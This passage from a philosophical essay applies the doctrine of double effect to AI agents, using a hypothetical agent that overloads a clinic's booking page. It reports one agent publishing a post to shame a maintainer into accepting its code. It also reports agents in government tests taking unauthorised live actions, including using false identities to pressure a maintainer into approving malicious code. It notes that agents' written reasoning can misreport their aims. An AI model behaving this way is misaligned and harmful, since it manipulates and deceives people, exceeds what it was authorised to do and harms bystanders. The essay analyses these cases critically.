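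The customer version also shows how a badly chosen reference set could make the test miss an intention. Suppose the only alternative is to fill the clinic's calendar with false bookings. This would also drive patients to the paid service, but it is worth 8 after a deduction of 2. If we hold fixed that patients fail to book, it is still worth 8, which is less than 9, so the test would no longer count that failure as intended. Both options keep patients from booking, so comparing them shows only why the agent preferred one method to the other. When we ask whether an agent meant to harm bystanders, the reference set should include an option that doesn't harm them.

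### From planned choices to learned behaviour

The test so far identifies what an agent meant to affect, but not which result it wanted. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer means to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that may follow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the result it values most among those it thinks possible.

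Ward and colleagues show that this added step can go wrong, using the example of a program that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user watches. The program can hold the user's attention by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot cause but which earns it an even higher score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition wrongly implies that the program intends the viewing while the user is asleep, because that is the best result, and does not intend the viewing it produces with addictive videos.

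Ward and colleagues correct the definition by fixing an outcome only in the circumstances where it gave the agent a reason to act. They prove that, under the corrected definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. In the customer version, firm A's agent might profit from a power cut at the clinic, but it could not intend the power cut unless its model included a way to cause one.

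Their definition also covers steps that the operator never mentioned. In another example, if a robot gets the beans, works the espresso machine and stops people from switching it off, all as steps towards its goal of fetching coffee, it intends every one of these. Similarly, harm to a bystander can be a means in an agent's plan even if nobody at the firm thought of it. Whether the operator intended the harm is a separate question.

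Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turn the doctrine's conditions into logic that a computer can check. Given a description of the situation and a value for each effect, their program tries to prove that the action meets conditions close to Mangan's four. The proportionality condition is numerical and requires the good to outweigh the harm by more than a set margin.

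They also state the condition that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, but leave it out of the program because it requires very difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations.

To check whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement about the things involved in the harm and tests whether the good effect still follows. The researchers tried this on versions of the switch and footbridge cases with two people to save. Without the statements about the person on the side track, the two still survive, so that person's death is a side effect. Without the statements about the person pushed in front of the trolley, nothing stops the trolley, so that person's death is a means. Pushing therefore fails this condition, while switching meets all the conditions.

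When firm A's agent is after customers, the method clearly classes the harm as a means, because nobody pays for the booking service once we delete the patients. When the agent is trying to make the rival miss its slot, the answer depends on how we describe the harm. If the harm is "the patients can't book", we delete the patients and the rival still misses its slot, so the harm is a side effect. If the harm is "the clinic's page fails for the patients", we have to delete the page as well. Nothing then makes the rival miss its slot, so the harm counts as a means, although nothing about the agent or the outage has changed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and mention a similar difficulty with events that share an object, such as hitting a window and breaking it.

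### The problem of closeness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also run into this difficulty, so it is more than a flaw in one program. In their variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five people unless it hits the man on the side track and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single-variable model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision, and conclude that intention depends on the choice of model.

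This is the problem of closeness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised it against the doctrine's standard example, a terror bomber who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The bomber's plan would work just as well if the civilians only seemed dead and came back to life after the war, so perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths either. But if this reasoning excuses him, it would excuse almost anyone. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, opens with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

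In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn tries to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something to further its purpose through their involvement. He calls this direct agency, and it doesn't require the harm itself to be useful. The terror bomber's plan works by involving the civilians, so it counts as direct agency whether he needs them to be dead or only to seem dead. Quinn thinks harm through direct agency can be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the same harm through indirect agency would need.

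Quinn's account works well for the customer version. It counts the harm to patients as direct agency because the agent used them to make money, even though the firm could say that its agent only needed them to look for another way to book, and that it would have been glad if none had been worse off. In the rival version, the patients played no part in anything that served the agent's purpose, and the plan would have worked equally well if no patient had visited the page that day. But the agent deliberately involved the clinic, by taking its page down, and the rival, by making it miss its slot. On Quinn's view, the same act can therefore be direct agency towards some victims and indirect agency towards others.

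William FitzPatrick keeps the traditional question of whether the agent intended the harm, but gives a stricter account of closeness. *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006) distinguishes harms that an intended result merely causes from harms that it constitutes. Blowing a person to pieces constitutes their death in the circumstances, so someone who intends the first cannot claim that the second was a side effect. In the rival version, the page being down while patients are trying to use it plausibly constitutes their being unable to book. FitzPatrick's account would then count their failure to book as intended, where Quinn's would not. If a patient became seriously ill weeks later because of the delay, the outage would only have caused the illness, which would remain a side effect.

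Lawrence Masek, by contrast, keeps a strict definition of intention, on which people intend only their ends and whatever they believe will help bring those ends about. On this definition, the agent that targeted the rival did not intend to keep patients from booking. Someone who accepts the definition can still condemn the run, but only on other grounds, for example that a firm has no right to take down a clinic's page to hurt a competitor.

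Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless conclude that the problem of closeness probably has no solution. They think we should stop relying on the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. They instead defend a principle close to Quinn's, under which intentions still matter but the judgment depends on how the agent meant to involve the victim.

Quinn's approach has its own problems. He justifies it partly by saying that direct agency treats the victim as available for one's purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, replies that people could do some apparently permissible things for the same objectionable reasons, so Quinn's justification would make those acts wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that direct agency covers some acts that defenders of double effect usually want to permit. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect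 his comrades deliberately involves himself in the rescue. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else pushed him onto it, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm, and consistency suggests that the soldier who jumps intends it too.

Quinn's question is still the most useful one for judging harm to bystanders. A judge can ask it separately about the patients, the clinic and the rival, and the answers depend less on how finely anyone describes the outage. If firm A's agent took the page down to hurt its rival, the patients' failure to book was a side effect of something the agent did deliberately to the clinic and the rival, which makes a plea of good intentions weak.

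### Evidence of an agent's aim

In real cases, the judge has to infer how much each outcome was worth to the agent. Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning as they work, and the record may contain a sentence such as "If the clinic's page is down, patients will come to us." This is strong evidence that the harm was a means, especially if the agent wrote it before acting and then did what it described.

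Ward and colleagues give a small example in which a model's written reasoning and its behaviour both show it treating one outcome as a means to another. They told GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at an animal. Once the user had said "monkey", the model hinted at the fruit.

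Written reasoning can also mislead. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that if we can't see inside a system and have to ask it for its intentions, we rely on it to report them honestly. The record may also be incomplete, or give a respectable reason that isn't the real one. Their own program doesn't solve this, because it needs the agent's intentions as an input. In the trolley simulation, they wrote in an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived the intention from that. They also imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Only information about their intentions tells the two cars apart.

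The other kind of evidence comes from changing the situation so that the harm is no longer useful and observing whether the agent changes course. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same result as their definition, which is based on the agent's own beliefs, if the agent always chooses the best action however the situation changes and switches only when switching is strictly better. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an AI agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored it and kept going to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places changed course to collect them.

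Investigators could do the same with a copy of firm A's agent and a replica of the booking page. They could run the agent once with the list of appointments already provided, once with the rival's slot cancelled, and once with the patients already using the paid service. An agent that sends heavy traffic only for speed should stop doing so in the first run but not in the others. If it stops only when the rival has no slot, the outage was a means of hindering the rival. If it stops only when the patients have already moved to the paid service, the outage was a means of getting them to move.

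The original logs can help even without a rerun. The page cannot handle more than 1,000 requests a minute, so an agent that is only trying to finish sooner gains nothing by sending 1,200. Traffic far above the limit suggests that the agent was trying to make the page fail, although a badly built agent that kept retrying could also produce it.

Behavioural tests have limits too:

- An agent may fail to notice that it already has what it wanted, and carry on regardless. The test would then miss an aim that the agent really had.
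- An agent may have several reasons, each sufficient alone, so removing one of them changes nothing. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.
- The agent's response may vary from run to run or with small changes in wording, so a single comparison shows little.
- The change may affect more than the outcome it is supposed to fix.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a request to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated the text, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it, since it refused once the user already knew. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, or the mention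 of an explosive may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

### Two attempts to pressure a maintainer

Two incidents from 2026, both involving maintainers of open-source projects, are examples of this evidence. Anyone may read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it, and the maintainers decide which changes go in.

In February, an AI agent proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer, *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh says the agent tried to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Malicious AI*).

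On Shambaugh's account, the attack was a means of changing his decision. If he had been going to accept the code anyway, the agent would have had no reason to publish. The agent's actions support this, since it published the post after he rejected the code and put the link where he would see it. Quinn's account would also rule out the excuse that the plan only needed Shambaugh to give way and that any lasting damage to his name was a side effect. The agent made him the subject of a public attack in order to change his decision, and that is direct agency.

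The agent may instead have written the post because it was trained on internet text, in which people often respond to having their work rejected with angry posts. In that case, the post may not have been a means of getting the code accepted. One could test this by rerunning the agent and accepting its code after it drafts the post but before it publishes. If it still publishes the post, it is not doing so to get the code accepted.

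A reader of Schneier's blog raised a different doubt, arguing that nobody can know the agent acted autonomously unless they have seen its prompt. If the operator had told it to attack anyone who rejected its code, the plan would have been at least partly the operator's. Shambaugh later reported that the operator had come forward, according to the title of a post listed in the AI Incident Database. Whatever the operator intended, the attack could have been a means in the agent's plan, because the same harm can be a means in both their plans.

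The other incident became public in August, when the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of agents' hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with some of its safeguards switched off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

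The pressure is easier to see as a means here than in the Matplotlib case. To solve its challenge, the agent chose a route that required the maintainer's approval. If approval had been certain, the false identities would have been pointless. According to Scientific American, the institute's report described signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours", which fits a plan that depended on the maintainer believing something false.

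It is less clear whom the agent thought it was deceiving. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. This matters because intention depends on belief. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, if the agent treated the maintainer as part of the exercise, it intended to deceive whoever was answering its messages, but not to deceive a real person outside the test. Whether the agent or the people running the test should have known better is a question about foresight.

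### Plans that no single agent holds

The tests so far apply to one agent at a time, but a plan may be spread across several. Suppose firm A, which sells the paid booking service, divides the work among three agents. One studies sales and recommends more activity at certain hours. Another sends heavy traffic to the clinic's page at those hours because it was told to check the page's reliability. A third advertises the paid service to patients whenever the page is down. Together they do what the single agent did when it was trying to gain customers, yet none of their records has to mention that an outage would bring in business.

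Testing each agent separately could miss the plan. If patients were going to use the paid service anyway, the traffic agent would still send its requests, because its task is to check the page. On its own, it does not intend to stop patients from booking. The sales agent may have noticed only that noon is a good time to be active, and the advertising agent only responds to outages.

Sometimes the explanation is simply that a fourth agent made the plan and gave each of the others only the part it needed. The plan is then that agent's, and its messages to the others are the place to look for it. Shared instructions from a person at the firm would have the same effect.

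If no agent made the plan, we can treat the three as a single system and ask whether that system would change course. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating a group as one agent when judging its blame, and the same approach can help with intention. Suppose the firm's software repeats whatever combination of tasks brought in the most money the week before. The combination that takes the page down survives because outages send patients to the paid service. Investigators could direct patients to the service even when the page was working, then wait several weeks. If the heavy traffic died away because it no longer raised sales, keeping patients from booking was a means in the functional sense, even though no agent had represented it as one.

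If the traffic continued unchanged, that would suggest the harm was a side effect. The firm may have profited from outages that its agents caused for unrelated reasons. Profit alone doesn't show that the firm planned the outages, but once it knows where the profit is coming from, letting the traffic continue is a separate choice.

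## How much an absence of intention excuses

To find out whether an agent's aim makes a moral difference, we have to hold everything else equal. Suppose, then, that firm A's agent is certain to keep 40 patients from booking, whether its aim is speed or winning customers for the firm's paid service. Suppose also that firm A knows firm B's agent will run fast.

An operator whose aim is speed can truthfully say that it never meant to keep anyone out, but this can be true of very different kinds of conduct. *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care* (Schwenkenbecher, 2014) divides the unintended harm that armies do to innocent people into negligent, oblivious, knowing and reckless damage. A firm that had no idea the page could fail and a firm that knew and didn't care both caused harm without intending it. Because firm A knew, it cannot plead ignorance, only a lack of intention, and philosophers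 disagree about how much that excuses.

### What might be wrong with aiming at harm

Cavanaugh's *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", which separates intending a result from merely foreseeing it. Anscombe was attacking the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who counted every foreseen consequence as intended. She imagined a man who supports a child. It would be wrong for him to stop paying in order to put pressure on somebody else. But suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support for the child. On Sidgwick's view, he would be as responsible for that loss as if he had stopped paying on purpose. He therefore has to weigh it against the disgraceful act, and may well choose the act. Anscombe worried that people who reason this way can justify doing almost anything by pointing to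 what will happen if they refuse.

The example does little to excuse firm A. The man's only alternative to letting the child down is a wrong act, whereas firm A could avoid locking patients out by finishing ten minutes later.

Joseph Boyle, who defends the Catholic form of double effect, argues that a moral tradition that forbids certain harms without exception has to apply the ban to intended harm and use a weaker standard for side effects. Nobody could be sure of obeying an exceptionless ban on *causing* those harms, because every available option may cause one, as when Foot's tram driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. But a person can always refrain from *aiming* at a harm. Boyle accepts that this argument justifies the doctrine only for people who believe in such bans. Few people think that keeping patients off a booking page for ten minutes is forbidden whatever the reason,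 so his argument supports the doctrine much better in cases of killing than in most cases involving software.

Thomas Nagel objects to letting the aim of causing harm guide what we do, and his argument doesn't depend on absolute bans. In his example, your friends are badly hurt after a car accident, and the only person nearby who could lend you a car has panicked and locked herself in a bathroom. You could make her cooperate by twisting her small grandchild's arm. If you try this and the child doesn't cry out, you will have to twist harder, because the plan works only if the child is in pain. By contrast, someone who merely foresees a harm has no reason to cause it another way if it doesn't happen.

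A critic can reply that a good aim also guides the action. You would stop twisting as soon as you had the car, and you would be delighted if the woman came out before you started. It isn't obvious why being guided by a harm as a means to a good end should be so much worse than acting in full knowledge that the same harm will result.

Quinn explains why direct agency is worse by appealing to the victim's rights. People have rights over their own lives, bodies and freedom, and he thinks there is a strong presumption against making them serve someone else's goal at the cost of those rights unless they volunteer. He also distinguishes exploiting a victim, where the agent gains from the victim's presence, from removing a victim who is in the way. Firm A exploits the patients when it drives them to its paid service, since it would earn nothing if they didn't exist. It removes an obstacle when it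 takes the page down to make a rival miss its slot, since it would benefit just as much if the rival had never existed. Quinn suggests that exploitation may be harder to justify.

But people harmed as a side effect have their own complaint. If a hurried firm locks a patient out, she can say it acted as though she weren't there. It's hard to show that being ignored is always a smaller insult than being used, though some people would prefer it.

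### Whether intention decides what may be done

In her paper on self-defence, Thomson gives her best-known objection to the doctrine of double effect. A pilot's superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks us whether he may do it. According to the doctrine, he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrify their country into surrender. Thomson finds it absurd that he should have to examine his own intentions to find the answer, since the bombs, the factory and the deaths would be the same either way. She concludes that his intention bears on what kind of person he is, but not on whether he may drop the bombs.

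Anscombe had already provided material for a reply in "War and Murder", where she ridiculed the idea that an intention is a little speech one makes to oneself. If it were, a servant could hold the ladder for his burglar master with a clear conscience, as long as he told himself that he only meant to keep his job. A person's intention depends on the plan they are following, which usually shows in their conduct. The pilot can therefore find out whether he is after the children by asking what he would do if the hospital were evacuated the night before. If he were after them, he would need a new target.

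This removes some of the strangeness, but Thomson can still point to a single raid in which both plans lead to exactly the same bombing. In that case, whether the doctrine permits the bombing depends on what the pilot would have done in other circumstances.

Thomson (1999), in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, applies the same thought to doctors. She rejects two moral arguments against legalising the practice. One relies on double effect, under which a doctor may give a fatal dose to relieve pain but not to end the patient's life. Thomson reasons that if we may encourage an act whatever the intention of the person who performs it, that person may perform it whatever their intention. The philosopher Alec Walen says that this doesn't follow. We might be right to want whichever pilot is flying to destroy the factory, and one of the pilots might still be wrong to do it. His objection matters whenever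 one party acts through another, as operators do through agents.

In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon says he found the explanation based on intention immediately appealing, but he sees two problems with it. He knows of no satisfying account of why it should matter morally whether a consequence is intended or merely foreseen. The distinction also seems to give the wrong answer in the loop case, where turning the trolley seems permissible even though the rescue depends on hitting the one man.

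Anyone who denies that intention affects whether an act is permissible still has to explain why nearly everyone condemns terrorism but believes that some wars are justified, even though wars also kill bystanders. Scanlon answers that killing is generally forbidden, but war creates a limited exception for attacks that bring a military advantage, such as destroying a weapons factory, if they keep the harm to civilians small and proportionate. The exception does not cover attacks whose only benefit comes from killing civilians. A pilot can check whether there is a factory without examining his motives. If he bombs a legitimate target within the rules, he acts permissibly even if he hates the civilians nearby, though his hatred shows that he is a terrible person.

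Scanlon's account is persuasive for the bombers, but it is harder to accept when the only thing wrong with an act is its aim. Suppose the clinic invites firm A to test how much traffic the page can take, and firm A accepts because it hopes to drive patients to its paid service. On Scanlon's view, firm A may run the test as long as it does only what the clinic asked. That seems right to me only if someone makes sure the firm stops on time. Scanlon can agree, because he allows that an intention can matter as evidence of what a person will do next.

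Some philosophers have tried to defend the doctrine by asking whether *somebody* could perform the act with a good intention, whatever the person actually performing it intends. The pilot could then get an answer without examining their own intentions. But somebody could also perform the act with a bad intention, and there seems to be no reason to give the imagined good intention more weight than the imagined bad one.

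### How often the distinction changes the verdict

Other critics say that harm foreseen with equal certainty should count equally. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett both attack the moral weight that the doctrine gives to intention. Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. On this view, Firm A has the same reason to avoid 40 lost bookings whether or not they are useful to its plan.

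Defenders of the doctrine don't claim that a side effect is free. McMahan (1994) notes that acts of war which harm innocent people as a side effect may be permissible only if they meet other conditions, for example that the harm is minimal and proportionate. Since Quinn asks only for a larger benefit when the agency is direct, the practical disagreement is confined to a certain range of cases, which an invented number can show. Suppose we measure benefits in bookings and require three times as much benefit when the harm is a means:

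| Benefit of the run | 40 patients locked out as a side effect | 40 patients locked out as a means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bookings | not justified | not justified |
| 80 bookings | justified | not justified |
| 200 bookings | justified | justified |

Intention changes the verdict only when the benefit is between 40 and 120. The ten minutes Firm A saved were worth 10 bookings, so the fact that it meant no harm doesn't change the verdict, even if Quinn is entirely right. For someone who believes, as Anscombe did about killing the innocent, that a certain harm is never permissible as a means, intention changes the verdict for any benefit above 40.

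Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the doctrine of double effect, doubts that there is a single principle whose effect could be measured. In her view, the standard examples are separate exceptions to the rule against causing harm, justified by different considerations. The examples fit this view quite well. A doctor who risks shortening a dying patient's life with painkillers usually has the patient's consent and a duty to relieve pain. The tactical bomber relies on rules about legitimate targets in war. The passer-by at the switch redirects a danger that already exists. None of these considerations helps firm A, which had no consent, no special duty to act quickly and no existing danger to redirect. If McIntyre is right, an operator who says the harm was only a side effect hasn't yet identified an exception that would justify it.

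A defender of double effect can answer that these considerations don't explain why harm seems worse when it is a means rather than a side effect, even with everything else the same. Psychologists have measured how many people share this intuition.

### What people judge

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. Each study asked what someone ought to do, and compared a harm caused as a means with a harm caused as a side effect. Studies that asked only about blame were left out. Lives were often at stake, but in one kind of case, spilled bleach is running towards five rare books. Many people find it more acceptable to divert the bleach towards a single book that belongs to someone else than to use that book as a barrier.

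People judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but how much worse depended heavily on physical contact. In many studies, the person who harms as a means pushes or bumps the victim, while the person who harms as a side effect touches nobody. For studies in which participants rated the act on a scale, the table gives the average difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary.

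| Design | All studies | With physical contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people rated each case | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people rated both cases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In studies that asked for a yes or no and described harm without physical contact, the odds of approving the harmful act were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. Most AI agents are software and don't touch anyone, so the smaller figures, for cases without contact, apply to them.

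Feltz and May consider several explanations. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect may have little influence on its own, and people may be reacting to a typical act of violence, which combines harm as a means with contact. Or contact may merely help people notice that someone is being used, as open eyes help you see that an object is red without making it red. They reject the most sceptical explanation because they think the small effect without contact is real. Individual studies are less consistent. One study that compared the loop case with a version in which a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway found 56% approval for the loop and 72% for the boulder, while another found 89% for both.

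Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a public website. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person at the switch, 72% in the loop case and 51% on the footbridge, and every country had the same order. The fall of 9 percentage points from the switch to the loop comes from making the death a means of the rescue. Support falls another 21 points when someone has to push a man with their hands. The percentages don't describe whole populations, because participants chose to visit the site and about a third were young, college-educated men, but the identical order across countries is harder to dismiss.

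Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people do not always work out what was intended before they judge an act. In 2003 he told people in a New York park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Of those who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Among those told instead that the programme would help the environment, with the chairman equally indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The sample was only 78 people, but later studies have repeatedly found the same asymmetry.

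Operators who say that a harm was unintentional should therefore expect many people to disagree, even if the harm was strictly a side effect. Feltz and May ask whether some trolley studies find so little difference between means and side effects because people treat every bad result as intentional. They doubt it. If people saw the workman's death at the switch as intended, approval should be low there too, and it is high. In several studies, people also rated harm as a side effect less intentional than harm as a means.

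Whether judgments about intention shape moral verdicts, or the reverse, matters to anyone who uses these judgments as evidence. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether a harm is a means or a side effect changes people's non-moral judgments about what someone intended, and that these judgments account for much of its effect on their moral verdicts. If so, people detect harm used as a means through the same ordinary ability to read plans that they use to understand someone making a cup of tea, rather than through a special moral sense.

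*Moral Bookkeeping* (2023) describes an asymmetry in which praise for a good outcome requires an intention but blame for a bad one does not. This leaves open whether intending a harm makes someone *more* blameworthy than foreseeing it. People can therefore blame Knobe's chairman without settling the dispute over double effect.

### Blame for machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply such judgments to AI. They gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

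Whether Jarvis knew it would pollute the water affected participants' judgments far more than any other factor. This knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and about 19% for wrongness. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant difference to how wrong the act seemed, and only a small difference to blame. Even when Jarvis knew it would pollute the water, participants tended to disagree that it *wanted* to. They still rated its blame above the midpoint of the scale in that case, for the person, the company and the robot alike.

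The experiment varied knowledge, not intention, so it doesn't measure how much worse people would think of Jarvis for polluting the water on purpose. But it does show that people still assign plenty of blame when there was no wish to harm.

Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain saved everyone. Stuart and Kneer hypothesize that when someone is really hurt, we look for a human who can answer for it and become less willing to blame a machine.

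These findings can't prove that aiming at harm is worse than foreseeing it. A belief can be common in 42 countries and still be false, and people may simply be reacting to morally irrelevant signs of violence. Defenders of double effect often argue that their principle explains firm common-sense judgments. If those judgments are weak when there is no physical contact, this argument is weak for harm by software. Quinn's argument about serving other people's goals is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how many people share a judgment.

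### Which reasons survive when a machine acts

An AI agent can intend harm in the functional sense, but whether this matters morally depends on why intention is thought to matter.

An algorithm in a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon may decide whether to harm someone, and whom. In *Autonomised Harming*, the philosopher Linda Eggert asks what then happens to the usual moral distinctions. She suggests that pushing a man off a footbridge to save others is wrong partly because it reflects badly on a person to treat somebody as a means. A robot has no such attitude, and no duties. If the wrong lay in the pusher's attitude, it would seem to disappear when a robot does the pushing, so people could make a forbidden act permissible by delegating it. Eggert calls this the problem of perverting permissibility. She presents it as a danger for our theories and suggests that we might avoid it by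 relying on the rights of victims, with rules such as "never kill civilians".

The argument's claim about the robot doesn't settle what the people who use it may do. If a robot has no duties, nothing is permitted or forbidden to it, just as a falling boulder has no permission to fall. People could still be forbidden to put the robot on the bridge. An engineer who puts it there to push people is using those people, and her attitude is as bad as if she had pushed them herself.

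Eggert's problem is more serious when nobody chose the harmful means. Suppose firm A tells its agent to find more customers, and the agent works out for itself that an outage would help. No human aimed to lock patients out, and the agent that did has no attitude to condemn. If only attitudes mattered, locking patients out to make money would in this case be morally the same as locking them out through haste.

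Eggert also argues for holding machines to stricter rules. A frightened soldier with seconds to decide may have a partial excuse for hurting innocent people. Machines have no such excuses, so she thinks we shouldn't allow them to do what we would merely forgive in a person. Firm A's agent was under no such pressure, so there is little reason to build into it the lapses we tolerate in a harried employee.

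Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what a human may not. One reason is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave and adjust their own conduct. Another is that the programmer doesn't yet know who the victims and beneficiaries will be. For example, if six people will later be placed at random, five on a trolley track and one on a footbridge, a robot that pushes the person off the footbridge to stop the trolley lowers each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. All six have reason to want the robot beforehand, although the one who ends up on the footbridge will no longer want it.

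This is a good argument when the people who bear the risk also share the benefit, but bystanders usually don't share it. The clinic's patients could lose bookings whether or not firm A's agent finds customers, and none of them would share in the firm's profits. Being unable to name the victims in advance doesn't excuse a firm that knows which group they will come from.

### Three grounds for a rule against harmful means

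A rule that forbids agents to use harm to bystanders as a means could be justified on the ground that such agents cause harm more reliably. Suppose a hurried pair of agents and an agent seeking customers each lock out 40 patients on the first day, and the clinic then doubles the page's capacity. The hurried agents do no more harm, but the agent seeking customers sends more traffic and locks out another 40. If it keeps overcoming the clinic's defences and locks out 40 patients a day, the total after thirty days will be 1,200, compared with 40 for the hurried pair. This is Nagel's point about twisting harder, and it doesn't depend on what the agent feels.

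Boyle's argument also applies to the design of AI agents. Every option open to an agent, including doing nothing, could break an absolute rule against causing harm, but an agent can always obey a rule against *aiming* at harm. The second rule is far from sufficient, because a careless agent can obey it while crashing every website it visits.

Reliability gives us a reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that a particular harm was worse because it was a means to an end. If firm A ran its agent once and then deleted it, the argument from repeated harm would no longer apply.

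The designer's or operator's attitude is a second possible ground. It applies if somebody at firm A asked for outages, or learned that outages were bringing in customers and kept the agent running, because from then on the firm has adopted the plan. It doesn't apply if the agent found the plan itself and nobody noticed. We can then criticise the firm for failing to look, but we could make the same criticism if it had failed to notice a side effect.

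That leaves the victim's claim, which I think is the best reason to treat harm used as a means differently. The patients never agreed to have their access to a doctor used to generate sales for firm A. They can object whether a manager or an agent thought of it, because they are objecting to what happened to them for the firm's benefit. Their claim is against the people who put the agent to work, so they don't have to suppose that software can violate a right.

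The patients lost the same bookings whether or not their exclusion was useful to anybody, and a critic will say that a patient in pain hardly cares which it was. But people commonly object to more than their loss when others profit from it, as they do when someone uses their photograph in an advertisement without asking. This further complaint is real but, for a lost booking, fairly small. It doesn't apply to Firm A's hurried run. The firm still knew that the run would lock out 40 people and went ahead to save ten minutes, and it owes them a justification for that.

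### Whether language models draw the distinction

A rule against harmful means is more useful if the models behind AI agents can recognise such means. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces 50 everyday dilemmas with eight versions each. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and residents lose the use of it for a while. The versions vary whether the loss is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acts or fails to stop a colleague.

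Researchers gave ten of the dilemmas, all with mild harms, to 100 people and to two models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Both the people and the models judged harm less permissible when it was a means rather than a side effect, and were more likely to say that the person intended it. The models' answers correlated with the people's. But GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote the dilemmas, so the researchers had to supervise that stage. Judging a finished story seems to have been easier for GPT-4 than constructing one, so an agent may also have trouble with the distinction when it constructs a plan.

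*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put the switch case to five leading models. All five said pulling the lever was permissible and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that pulling the lever minimises overall harm. The same explanation would support pushing the man off the footbridge, so agreement about the switch case doesn't show whether a model distinguishes means from side effects.

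Even a clear result would be weak evidence about morality itself. Models learn from human writing, including decades of argument about trolley problems, so their agreement with us is not independent evidence. The result would also be weak evidence about how models behave. A model can rate deception as wrong in a questionnaire and still deceive a maintainer when its task seems to require it, so operators need to test what the agent does.

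In the study by Fränken and colleagues, human participants' permissibility ratings fell by an estimated 0.09 when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and by 0.24 when it depended on the person's choice rather than being something that would have happened anyway. For these mild harms, at least, people cared more about whether the harm could have been avoided than about whether anyone intended it.

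## Could the harm have been avoided, and was it proportionate?

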